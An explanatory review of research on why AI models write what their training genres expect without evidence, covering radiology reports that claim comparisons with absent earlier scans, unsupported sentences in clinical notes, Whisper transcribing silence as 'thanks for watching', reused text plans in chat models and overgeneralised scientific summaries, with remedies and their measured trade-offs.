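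The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes software that joins documents and cuts them about every 16,000 tokens, but uses a mask to separate the documents within each sequence. The model also isn't trained on the first token of a new document, so it doesn't learn to predict how one document begins from how another ended.

Cuts cause a particular problem for models that work as agents. A record of an agent's work usually defines its tools, such as a file search, only at the start, so a cut separates later uses of a tool from the instructions for using it. Alibaba therefore adopted best-fit packing for its coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with 73 billion training tokens in which joining and cutting broke up 30.2% of documents. The resulting model returned an empty answer to 38.9% of requests to fix a software bug,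 compared with 25.0% for the version trained with best-fit packing.

Keeping documents whole may account for only part of that difference. Basic best-fit packing reduced empty answers only to 36.3%. Most of the improvement came when the developers also changed how they handled documents too long for one sequence. Discarding those documents worked about as well as cutting them into full-length pieces.

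Any packing method has to cut a document that is longer than the training sequence. *Improving Continual Pre-training Through Seamless Data Packing* (2025) overlaps neighbouring pieces of a long document, so that text just after a cut also appears in another piece with the words that precede it. With longer sequences, fewer documents have to be cut. DeepSeek-V4's training ends with sequences of a million tokens, enough for the whole of *Moby-Dick*, but it starts with sequences of about 4,000, which are too short for many reports and scientific papers.

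## What does a model write when a medical report expects a comparison it cannot make?

Even an uncut training document can lack the evidence for what it states. In radiology, the missing evidence is usually the earlier scan that led the radiologist to write "unchanged".

Ramesh and colleagues searched the MIMIC-CXR reports for 18 words that signal a comparison, such as "unchanged", "stable" and "worse", and found at least one in 76.3% of the reports. The share that compare scans may be lower, because the most common word, "change", also appears in phrases such as "degenerative changes in the spine", which describe the patient's present condition.

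They also give examples of what automatic systems wrote without an earlier scan. One wrote "Heart size remains mildly enlarged", from which a doctor can at least learn that the heart is too big. Another wrote "The cardiac and mediastinal silhouettes are stable", which, like "cardiac size is unchanged", leaves the doctor unsure whether the heart is enlarged. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, point out that a false "stable" can also delay treatment, and a false "worsening" can lead to unnecessary procedures.

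### Removing the comparisons from the training reports

Ramesh and colleagues tried to solve the problem by editing the training text. They used 103 reports they had edited by hand to train and test a small language model that marks each word to keep or remove. Running it on the whole collection reduced the number of comparison words from 259,376 to 82,074. The edits sometimes left fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours." The missing word was probably "unchanged", and an editor who sees only the text cannot know what should replace it.

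Ramesh and colleagues used the edited reports to retrain a system that selects existing reports or sentences to match an X-ray. Its scores rose slightly on test reports from which medical experts had removed the comparisons. But this is little evidence about learned habits, because a system that copies text will copy fewer comparisons if its collection contains fewer. They also did not count the comparisons in the system's output.

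*Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* found that RadTex, a model that writes its own text, referred to earlier exams in 43.0% of its reports, although it was given none. Retraining it with the sentences that mentioned earlier exams removed from the training data cut these references by 99.8%.

This is close to a causal test because the researchers changed only the text the model learned from. The X-rays stayed the same, so misreading them cannot explain why the references disappeared. Deleting sentences also shortened the training reports, which could explain some of the fall but not nearly all of it.

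However, the 99.8% covers only some comparisons. The researchers deleted sentences containing "prior" or "compar" (which catches "compared" and "comparison") and used the same word search to count the references afterwards. A sentence such as "Heart size is stable" would be neither deleted nor counted. A sample report from the final model, trained on the filtered text, includes one: "Mediastinal contours are stable in appearance." RadTex seems to have stopped using the wordings that were removed from its training text and kept at least one that remained. That fits the idea that it learned the wording from the reports, but it doesn't show how many unsupported comparisons the model still made.

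The experiment also leaves open whether RadTex used the current X-ray when it mentioned an earlier one. Patients with tubes or surgical wires have probably had other scans, so the model may have learned to mention an earlier exam when these devices appear. Filtering the reports would have removed that association too. Counting the references separately for X-rays with and without such devices would help test this.

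Deleting whole sentences lowered CheXpert F1, a score for naming the right conditions, by 4.0%. This may be because some of the deleted sentences also contained diagnoses. In one report that Ramesh and colleagues reproduce, a sentence that begins "Compared to the prior radiograph" goes on to diagnose pneumonia, so deleting the sentence also removes the diagnosis.

### Training on pairs of reports

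Banerjee and colleagues tried to suppress unsupported comparisons in a model that already made them. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. To create the pairs, they had GPT-4 edit 19,806 reports from MIMIC-CXR. GPT-4 copied lines that made no comparison, rewrote comparisons that also contained other information ("Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present") and marked lines that only made a comparison, such as "Cardiac size is unchanged", for deletion. The edited report was the preferred answer in each pair, and the original was the rejected one.

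Training compares the model with a fixed copy of itself from before DPO. In simplified notation:

gain(report) = Σ w_i × [log p_new(line i) − log p_old(line i)]

loss = −log σ(β × [gain(preferred report) − gain(original report)])

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to a line, based on the X-ray and the lines before it, and p_old is the probability that the fixed copy gives to the same line. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The weight w is 1 for lines that GPT-4 rewrote or deleted, and γ for lines that it copied. Standard DPO has γ = 1, and with γ = 0 the copied lines don't count.

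Suppose γ is 0 and training has raised the log-probability of "Consolidation is present" by 2 and lowered that of "Consolidation has worsened" by 3. The difference in gain is 5, so the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.47. Before training, both gains were 0 and the loss was 0.69.

Banerjee and colleagues introduced the weights because most lines in an original report are correct, and standard DPO penalises them along with the faulty one. But the same lines appear in the preferred report, where DPO rewards them, so the two effects should largely cancel out.

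They tested the models on 1,383 studies and counted the lines that contained any of 43 words or word parts associated with comparisons. A radiologist or a trainee radiologist also reviewed the output for 33 of the studies without knowing which model had written it.

| Model | Lines per report with a comparison | Reports with at least one | Lines per report, expert count | Reports with a major error, expert review |
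|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.34 | 51.6% | 0.97 | 64% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on edited reports | 1.28 | 56.0% | 0.97 | 61% |
| DPO, γ = 1 | 0.42 | 27.4% | 0.52 | 64% |
| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 20.9% | 0.30 | 85% |
| DPO, γ = 0 | 0.39 | 25.2% | 0.39 | 70% |

All three versions of DPO removed more than two-thirds of the comparisons. The word search overcounts slightly. In the expert sample, it found 0.76 comparisons per report, while the experts found 0.63. One likely reason is that its word list includes "lower", which also appears in "left lower lobe".

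The version with γ = 0.5 made the fewest comparisons, but the experts found major errors in 28 of its 33 reports, compared with 21 for the original model. A difference of seven reports could conceivably be due to chance. However, RadGraph-F1, an automatic score for the accuracy of the findings, also fell from 0.20 to 0.17.

This version's result is odd, because a weight between 0 and 1 should give a result between the other two. Banerjee and colleagues report only one training run for each setting, so this model may just have moved further from the original than the others did. If so, the extra errors could come from suppressing comparisons more strongly and have little to do with the weights. The original model already made major errors in nearly two-thirds of its reports, so false comparisons were only part of its problem.

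The prompts may have encouraged some of the comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues included the original report's "comparison" section with the X-ray when there was one. This section normally lists the earlier exams that the radiologist consulted, so the model could have evidence that an earlier scan existed but no information about what had changed.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning failed

Ordinary fine-tuning on the edited reports barely reduced the comparisons, and Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone cannot eliminate them. That seems to conflict with RadTex, which stopped referring to earlier exams after a change in data alone.

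But the edited reports still contained many comparisons. GPT-4 sometimes missed them or removed only one of several in a line. The same word search found comparisons in 58,512 lines of the training reports before editing and 23,169 after, a reduction of about 60%. The edited reports averaged 1.17 such lines each, close to the 1.28 that the fine-tuned model wrote. The model may simply have learned how often comparisons occurred in its examples. The training was strong enough to change the model in other ways, since its RadGraph-F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.26.

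DPO probably worked better despite the same flawed edits because it learns from the difference between the two reports in a pair. Comparisons that GPT-4 failed to remove appear in both reports and have little effect on the loss, while those it removed appear only in the original, so DPO makes them less likely.

RadTex also had an easier task, because its second training run started without the habit of writing comparisons. A model that already has this habit must unlearn it, and ordinary fine-tuning makes a phrase less likely only indirectly, by making other wording more likely. Researchers could test how much this matters by fine-tuning Banerjee's original model on reports with all comparisons removed.

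### Supplying the earlier scan

A model that has learned never to compare scans is less useful to a doctor who has two of them. Li and colleagues raise this objection to cleaning the training data, and it also applies to DPO. Ideally, the model would learn to write "unchanged" only when it has something to compare.

*Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* describes an attempt to teach MedGemma-4B when to make comparisons. The researchers fine-tuned it with up to two of the patient's earlier studies, where available, and other context such as the reason for the exam. They instructed it to make a comparison only if there were earlier studies. They then tested it without any of this context and searched its reports for comparison words.

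| Section of the report | Trained without context | Trained with context |
|---|---|---|
| Findings (detailed observations) | 22.9% | 10.7% |
| Impression (short conclusion) | 43.8% | 25.8% |

The model made far fewer unsupported comparisons, and its accuracy without context hardly changed. On the main test set, its findings score rose from 40.2 to 40.6, and its impression score fell from 52.7 to 51.6. With context, it scored 43.4 for findings and 57.1 for the impression.

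A quarter of the impressions still contained a comparison word. Some may be harmless, since "increased" can describe a single image. Others may come from the training data. A patient's first scan in the collection may not be their first ever, so its report may compare it with an earlier scan that the researchers could not supply.

The clinical text supplied with an image can also mislead a model. In an example from *CCD* (2025), the model receives a single frontal X-ray, but the text mentions earlier X-rays and a side view. A model that relies on this text may describe images it was not given.

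Even with both scans, a model can describe the change wrongly. *TIM* (2026) describes a model that uses the earlier and current studies together. In one case the model correctly reported an unchanged enlarged heart, but in another it failed to describe the rapid shrinking of a small patch in the right lung. *STRIVE* (2026) gives a language model a report from one of the two studies, the time between them and estimates of how likely each condition is in each image. The model must use these to label each notable change, for example as "new" or "resolved". Under its instructions, any finding the model leaves out counts as unchanged, so the system records a missed change as no change.

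### Suppressing or catching comparisons without retraining

Li and colleagues alter the model's activations as it writes, without retraining it. They compare the activations for pairs of reports on the same X-ray, one with comparisons and one without. The differences also reflect medical content, because some comparisons go with particular diseases. So they sort the findings into groups such as "improved", "worsened" and "unchanged", and find the main direction of difference in each. They then make these directions perpendicular to one another and average them, which should preserve the act of comparing that the groups share and cancel out much of the rest. At each step of writing, the software pushes the activations away from this average direction. A hospital could switch this off whenever an earlier scan is available.

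BiomedGPT, a medical vision-language model, went from writing 0.22 sentences with comparison words per report to 0.16 on MIMIC-CXR, and from 0.24 to 0.14 on a second collection. The number hardly fell on a third. But on MIMIC-CXR, the share of all words that belonged to comparison phrases only fell from 0.81% to 0.79%, which suggests that the reports contained fewer comparisons largely because they were shorter. In one published example, a five-sentence report became "mild pulmonary edema with bilateral pleural effusions".

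The method had no effect on another model, LLaVA-Med. Li and colleagues attribute this to how the model combines images and text. A simpler explanation is that its reports already contained almost no comparison words.

They also found that the model's attention to the X-ray concentrated on the windpipe for "endotracheal" but was scattered for "unchanged" and "stable". They take this as a sign that the prior overrides the image. But a comparison, like a hallucinated object in a photograph, has no single place in the image, so scattered attention is weak evidence that the prior is the cause.

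Another approach is to let the model write freely and then filter out suspect reports. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, generated ten more reports for each X-ray and measured how well the original agreed with them. Rejecting the reports with the least agreement lowered the share of remaining reports that mentioned earlier exams, while rejecting reports at random made no difference. A model with no evidence about change may write "improved" in one version and "stable" in the next, which would explain why the method catches some of these claims.

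Checking for agreement across repeated generations should work less well on a phrase that the model writes every time. Wang and colleagues found that agreement was a poor guarantee of accuracy. The sentence with the most agreement was the most accurate one in only 59.1% of reports, although the sentence with the least agreement was the least accurate one in 82.9%.

### Clinical notes

Readers also expect doctors' notes to have certain parts, and a model may have to fill them in even when the conversation never covered them. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 in 18 set-ups to write notes on 25 mock consultations, producing 450 notes. Doctors checked all 12,999 sentences against the transcripts and found 191 (1.47%) that the transcripts did not support. Of these, 43% were fabrications and another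 30% were negations, which often contradicted what someone had said. The doctors judged 84 of the 191 to be major errors, meaning they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

Major errors were most common in the plan, the section that sets out tests, treatment and follow-up. Fabrications also appeared mainly there. Asgari and colleagues give a figure of 21% for major errors in the plan. If that is a percentage of all 191 sentences, the plan contained about 40 of the 84 major errors.

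This would be expected if GPT-4 filled gaps in the plan with what doctors usually recommend, but there are other explanations. The plan comes near the end of a note, where errors tend to be more common. Asgari and colleagues don't report how many sentences each section has, so the plan may have more errors partly because it is longer. One unsuccessful set-up, which extracted a list of facts before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 unsupported sentences, so it may partly explain the pattern across sections.

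Revising GPT-4's prompt reduced major unsupported statements from four to one across 25 notes. Asgari and colleagues attribute this partly to the revised prompt's instruction to write "unknown" when information is missing. But the earlier prompt already told GPT-4 to write "not mentioned" in such cases, and the revision changed many other things, so the benefit of marking missing information remains untested.

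*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for research on medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, which puts this result at the bottom of the range. However, 1.47% of sentences works out to 0.42 unsupported sentences per note, so a doctor who reads several notes a day would regularly see an unsupported sentence.

Some unsupported statements are stock phrases, like the farewells in transcripts of silent recordings. Wael Salloum, a co-founder of the clinical AI company Mendel, told the medical news site MDedge that summaries sometimes contained "no known drug allergies" for patients who had drug allergies. This is an anecdote from someone in the industry, but the phrase is a standard entry in a medical history, and a false entry could lead a doctor to prescribe a dangerous drug.

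Forms create a similar pressure because they have a space for each value. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool for hospitals in Taiwan that sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. The developers told the model not to add values and required nurses to check every note, but they still considered the risk too high, so they stopped using the model for vital signs and now display the recorded values directly.

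A form doesn't always lead a model to invent what is missing. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), a language model moved the contents of existing reports into templates. Trainee radiologists found unsupported content in only 5 of 513 X-ray reports and 6 of 407 CT reports. Among the 100 reports with the lowest automatic scores, the main fault was missing information in 63 and invented information in 4. This task was easier than describing an X-ray, because the model had a written report to copy from.

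## What does a speech recogniser write when nobody is speaking?

The correct transcript of a recording of an empty room is blank, so any word a speech recogniser writes for it is a hallucination. A radiology model, by contrast, still has an X-ray to describe when there is no earlier scan.

Most research on this problem concerns Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. It is no longer the most accurate, but *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that people still download one version, large-v3, about 4.6 million times a month.

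*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022) describes a speech recogniser with two parts. An encoder turns up to 30 seconds of audio into activations. A decoder, which the paper calls an "audio-conditional language model", then writes the transcript one token at a time, using those activations and the words it has already written. The model was trained on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. When there is no speech, the decoder should output a special no-speech token. If it writes a sentence instead, the wording must come mainly from what it learned in training about which words are likely.

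During development, Whisper also guessed the names of speakers, and almost always got them wrong. Many transcripts on the internet include speakers' names, but 30 seconds of audio rarely reveals them. Radford and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the model on transcripts without names and report that it stopped guessing, but they give no figures, so it is unclear how complete the change was. As with removing mentions of earlier exams from radiology reports, changing the training text removed an unsupported convention.

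### "Thanks for watching"

*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Barański and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech. The model wrote text for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up 24.76% of these hallucinations and "thanks for watching" 10.32%. Others were subtitle credits.

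Some of these phrases are better evidence of a convention than others. People say "thank you" in all kinds of conversation, so the model could have learned it anywhere. "Thanks for watching" points to the end of a video, but presenters say it aloud, so it is often a correct transcription. Subtitle credits are the best evidence because people write them but hardly ever say them.

Healy (2025), in *The Sound of Silence*, quotes a user whose German transcripts contained "Untertitelung des ZDF für funk, 2017", which credits the broadcaster ZDF with the subtitles. Another user's Romanian transcripts ended with a reminder to like and subscribe. The credit probably appears because subtitlers often put one at the end of a video, when nobody is speaking, and a model trained on such videos learns to write a credit for silence. OpenAI has not released the training data, so this is an inference, but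 it is hard to think of another source for a dated credit to a German broadcaster.

The endings also appear in transcripts of real speech. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in four of 16 transcribed conversations, one of which ended with a subtitle credit.

But videos don't explain everything Whisper writes. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) ran large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 clips of city noise, each lasting up to four seconds. The model transcribed 55.2% of them as "so", a word that often begins a spoken sentence but isn't a way to end a video. A four-second noise may resemble a pause in a conversation more than the end of a recording.

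### Counting the failures

Published hallucination rates for large-v3 on UrbanSound8K range from 76% to almost 100%, mostly because researchers count differently. Wang and colleagues counted every transcript that wasn't empty and got 99.97%. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.98% after applying Whisper's own filter, which discards a transcript if the no-speech token has a high probability and the words have a low one. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala discarded every transcript with a no-speech probability above 0.6, regardless of the words' probability, and got 76.08%.

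The rate also depends on whether punctuation counts as output. Zolkepli tested large-v3 on 42 clips of room tone, the faint background noise of a quiet room. The model produced output for every clip, but only 61.9% of the outputs contained words. The rest contained only punctuation marks, such as a full stop.

Users may get the higher rates in practice. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a popular program for running models, doesn't offer Whisper's filters.

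### Pauses in real conversations

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper on 13,140 short interview segments, some from speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They transcribed every segment twice in spring 2023, looked for extra words that differed between the two runs, and checked these cases by hand. They confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Of the affected transcripts, 38% contained something harmful, such as invented violence, a false illness or a website link.

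Only 8% of the affected transcripts contained language typical of videos, such as thanks to viewers or website links, possibly because the speaker's words gave the decoder something else to continue. After a remark about bread and peanut butter, Whisper apparently switched to writing a recipe. One run added a line about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the other added a step with egg wash. The method also probably undercounts stock phrases, because it misses any phrase that Whisper adds in the same words both times.

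Whisper hallucinated in 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of the segments from other speakers. The speakers with aphasia were silent for 41% of the time on average, compared with 15% for the other speakers. More silence was associated with more hallucinations in a statistical model that also accounted for aphasia, age and other factors. By the model's estimate, a rise in silence from 15% to 41% multiplies the odds of a hallucination by about e^(0.951 × 0.26), or 1.28. But the actual rates differ by a factor of about 1.4, so pauses probably explain only part of the gap.

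In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it hallucinated on only 12 of the 187 segments. Koenecke and colleagues attribute the drop to the update. However, they had chosen these segments because Whisper had hallucinated on them before, and its hallucinations varied from run to run, so some would have disappeared without the update.

### Is the decoder to blame?

Other kinds of speech recogniser write less when there is no speech. Wang and colleagues compared Whisper with Conformer-CTC-Large, which labels short stretches of audio, can label them as blank, and has no decoder that predicts each word from the words before it. Conformer-CTC-Large wrote text for 13.52% of the city noises, compared with 99.97% for Whisper. This suggests that Whisper's decoder is largely responsible for the difference, but the two systems were also trained on different data.

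Aparin and colleagues found signs of the problem before the decoder writes anything. They used the encoder's activations to predict which non-speech clips would produce text. For large-v3, the prediction ranked a clip that produced text above one that didn't in roughly 77 to 80% of pairs. Altering these activations reduced the share of clips with text from 86.88% to 27.33%. The encoder may therefore represent some noises similarly to speech, in which case the failure would arise partly there. That could explain why Whisper produces text for some clips and not others, but not why it writes subtitle credits.

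The change also raised the character error rate on two collections of Chinese speech from about 10% to 60% or more. Aparin and colleagues attribute this partly to the tool they used to alter the activations, which had probably not been trained on Chinese.

### Learning to write nothing

One remedy is to train the model on recordings of silence and noise paired with blank transcripts. *Swedish Whispers; Leveraging a Massive Speech Corpus for Swedish Speech Recognition* (2025) describes a version of Whisper whose training data included 100 hours of such recordings.

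Training a model to write nothing for noise risks teaching it to write nothing for speech too. When Wang and colleagues trained Whisper's whole decoder on noise alone, it produced text for only 0.01% of the city noises. But its word error rate on clear English speech rose from about 2% to 100%, presumably because it no longer wrote anything.

Zolkepli therefore measures how often a model writes words when nobody speaks and how often it correctly transcribes Whisper's stock phrases when someone actually says them. The comparison includes a Malay version of Whisper turbo (a smaller relative of large-v3) whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training data.

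| Model | Words on room tone | Words on other non-speech sounds | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 89.9% | 69.8% |
| Whisper turbo | 59.5% | 80.7% | 68.0% |
| Malay version of turbo | 16.7% | 9.3% | 41.1% |

Zolkepli concludes that the Malay model has learned to suppress text, not to recognise silence. The recovery figure alone doesn't establish this, because the spoken phrases cover 83 languages and the model was specialised for Malay. Another Malay version of Whisper recovered even fewer phrases (31.3%), yet it still wrote words for 76.0% of the non-speech sounds. The Malay version of turbo left out the speech in 58.0% of recordings of repeated words or phrases, which is better evidence for Zolkepli's conclusion.

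To see the difference between suppression and discrimination, suppose a model writes "thanks for watching" whenever its prior for the phrase plus the evidence from the audio is above zero.

| Model | Prior | Evidence from silence | Evidence from the spoken phrase | Total in silence | Total when spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| After suppression | −4 | −1 | 3 | −5 | −1 |
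| After discrimination | 2 | −4 | 3 | −2 | 5 |

The original model writes the phrase both when someone says it and when the audio is silent. Suppression lowers the prior so far that the model misses the phrase even when someone says it. Discrimination leaves the prior unchanged and makes the model respond more strongly to silence, so the model writes the phrase when someone says it and omits it when the audio is silent.

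### Examples where the phrase is correct

To teach this distinction, Zolkepli collected 40,891 phrases that Whisper tends to invent, in 100 languages. Many were one-off fragments, so Zolkepli kept only those that occurred at least twice and used text-to-speech software to read them aloud. This produced 22,845 training clips in which the stock phrase was the correct transcript.

Zolkepli then fine-tuned large-v3 in 33 different ways, once with these clips and once without them each time. Both versions also trained on noise, music and silence with blank transcripts. Adding the spoken phrases made the model recover more of them in 32 of the 33 pairs. In 31 pairs, it also made the model write words for fewer of the real recordings that contained no voice. This happened even though the models trained on spoken phrases saw fewer blank transcripts, since every run used the same number of training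 clips.

The best model wrote words on one of the 42 room-tone clips (2.4%) and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. The room-tone clips cover only six kinds of background noise, each at seven lengths.

| Measure | Original large-v3 | Without spoken phrases | With spoken phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words on real recordings without a voice | 99.9% | 15.0% | 47.8% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8% | 51.1% | 82.7% |
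| Word error rate, clear English | 3.5% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Average character error rate, 58 languages | 30.5% | 68.0% | 39.8% |

This is one of the two pairs in which the spoken phrases made the model write more on recordings without a voice. The model with the spoken phrases is still better for most purposes, because the other model in the pair lost much of its ability to transcribe speech. But it wrote words on almost half of these recordings and became less accurate across languages than the original. The original's 99.9% is not a typical rate, because Zolkepli had collected recordings on which Whisper failed.

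Zolkepli did not test whether the added speech had to be stock phrases. Most of the other speech in the training data was Malay, so 22,845 clips of different sentences in the same 83 languages might have worked as well. Comparing the two would show whether a model needs examples of "thanks for watching" used correctly or just more varied speech. The test voices were also synthetic, so part of the improved recovery may come from training on synthetic voices.

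Wang and colleagues reduced the problem without training on any speech. Each decoder layer has 20 attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism), and they trained only the three that they had found contributed most to the problem. Afterwards, the model wrote text for 15.51% of the city noises, down from 99.97%, while its word error rate on clear English rose only from 2.12% to 2.19%.

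This suggests that blank transcripts can be enough. However, most of Zolkepli's models trained without the spoken phrases also stayed accurate on clear English, yet none of them recovered more than about 60% of the phrases. An English audiobook test therefore can't show whether Wang's model still transcribes "thanks for watching" when someone says it.

### Blocking the text without retraining

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala try to make Whisper recognise silence by altering the decoder's activations as it runs. They first collect activations for two groups of non-speech clips, those on which Whisper writes text and those on which it correctly writes nothing. They subtract one group from the other, clip by clip, and find the main directions in which they differ. For a single direction b of length 1, the software then changes each activation h to

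h′ = h − α (h · b) b

Setting α = 1 removes the component of h along b. For example, if h is (3, 4) and b is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). For large-v3, the method removes four such directions at one layer. Removing them raises the probability of the no-speech token, so Whisper's filter discards more of the false transcripts.

Applying the change to every recording also makes Whisper discard real speech. A gated version first runs Whisper normally and applies the change only if the no-speech probability is at least 0.05. The table compares both versions with two common remedies. A phrase filter deletes known hallucinations from the finished transcript, and the voice detector in WhisperX, a set of tools built around Whisper, removes stretches without speech before transcription.

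| Method | Non-speech clips with text, average of three collections | Clear speech wrongly discarded | Word error rate, clear speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 47.2% | 0.04% | 4.06% |
| Phrase filter | 44.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Voice detector | 5.2% | 0% | 2.67% |
| Projection, always on | 0.9% | 10.50% | 12.95% |
| Projection, gated | 4.1% | 2.86% | 6.17% |

The voice detector offers the better trade-off here. It let through only slightly more false text than the gated projection and discarded none of the speech. But the speech in this test comes from audiobooks, where voices are easy to detect, and detectors vary in accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite another detector, Silero, that classified only 61% of clips correctly on a collection of environmental sounds. Projection has the advantage of needing no separate detector.

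The phrase filter did little because its list came from only 1,200 clips and missed most of what Whisper wrote for the others. A longer list catches more. Zolkepli's contains the exact text of 53.6% of large-v3's transcripts for real recordings without a voice. But it also matches roughly 18 to 22% of transcripts for clips that do contain speech, so a filter could delete a "thank you" that someone said. A phrase filter is safer if it runs only after a voice detector has found no speech.

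*CrisperWhisper* (2024) checks the timing of each word instead. This version of Whisper records when each word begins and ends. To remove repeated words that the model adds during pauses, its developers delete any word that lasts less than 50 milliseconds. Unlike a phrase filter, this method can keep a "thank you" if each word lasts at least that long.

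## Do chat models and research agents fill summaries and reports with what the genre expects?

Unlike "Thanks for watching", which is a single phrase with a fixed place, an obituary or a research report has a series of parts that readers expect. A model that has learned to include these parts may have no information for some of them.

### Reused plans

*QUDSIM* (Namuduri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the plans of texts by the questions each passage answers. It draws on Questions Under Discussion, a linguistic theory that treats a text as a series of answers to unstated questions. A passage of an obituary, for example, might answer "What were this person's main achievements?" Two obituaries that answer the same questions in the same order share a plan, even if one is about a chemist and the other about a singer.

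Their measure, QUDsim, uses GPT-4o to divide each text into passages, strip out names and details, and write one or two questions for each passage. GPT-4o then looks for sentences in the other text that answer those questions. The score from passage A in one text to passage B in the other is

score(A → B) = average over A's questions of (answering sentences in B / answering sentences in B's whole text)

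Suppose A produces two questions. If B contains three of the four sentences that answer the first and one of the two that answer the second, the score from A to B is (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. QUDsim repeats the calculation from B to A and takes the harmonic mean of the two scores, which stays low if either is low. If the second score is 0.5, the final score is 0.56.

Namuduri and colleagues collected 90 texts by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 10 by people. The models wrote obituaries, short stories and blog posts, half of them from slightly altered versions of the prompts used for the other half. In one prompt, the head of NASA has to tell the incoming president why it is a secret that the Earth is flat. In the altered version, the secret is that the Earth is at the centre of the solar system. Gemini's stories for both prompts, and GPT-4o's for the first, had much the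 same plot: a leader learns the secret, hears why the public must not know, and reflects on the burden of preventing an upheaval. A person who answered the first prompt wrote the story as a recollection.

Obituaries that different models wrote for different people had more similar plans than obituaries by different human writers. The human-written obituaries all came from the *New York Times*, whose house style should have made them more alike, if anything.

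The table gives the average number of times that two or three consecutive passages in one text matched the same number of consecutive passages in another.

| Writers compared | Two passages in a row | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4o | 1.20 | 0.27 |
| Gemini and GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Claude and people | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o and people | 0.40 | 0.00 |
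| Gemini and people | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The models mostly resemble each other more than they resemble people, although Claude shared slightly more two-passage sequences with people than with Gemini. The human texts were more than twice as long, which gave them more chances to contain a matching sequence.

QUDsim is a rough measure. When six linguistics students matched passages by hand, its matches agreed with theirs at an F1 score of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement. A method that counts shared words scored 0.30. The task is hard for people too, since the passages that two students chose overlapped by only 56% on average. GPT-4o also writes the questions and finds the answers, so it may be better at recognising plans like its own. This could partly explain why GPT-4o's texts scored as the most similar to those of the other models.

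A model can reuse a plan without making unsupported claims, as when every obituary it writes covers the person's achievements accurately. The risk comes when the plan calls for information that the material doesn't contain, such as who survived the deceased. Namuduri and colleagues did not check any facts, and the obituary prompts gave only a name and a date of death, so the obituaries had little input to contradict.

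The uniformity is also hard to explain by pretraining alone. The researchers sampled from the models at settings that don't alter their probabilities, so if the models had simply absorbed human conventions, their plans should have varied about as much as people's. Something probably narrowed the plans later, most likely fine-tuning on a preferred style of answer. Comparing these models with ones that have had only pretraining would test this.

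### Limited findings in general terms

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested whether models' summaries describe findings more broadly than the original papers do. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of them based on abstracts and 600 on full medical articles.

They counted a conclusion as generalised if it made a claim about a whole category without saying how many of its members the claim covered ("parental warmth is protective"), put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. This table shows the percentage of texts with a generalised conclusion for 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which had one to begin with.

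| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also asked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies made most of them generalise more. Across all the abstract summaries, the instruction multiplied the odds of a generalised conclusion by 1.90. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to how people think of something more when told not to, but they did not test the idea. Most readers may not count a change of tense as an inaccuracy, which would explain why the instruction didn't reduce generalisation but not why it increased it.

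For the full articles, they compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those that experts write for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the share of summaries with a generalised conclusion differed by a smaller factor. An increase from 20% to 55%, for example, multiplies the odds by 4.9.

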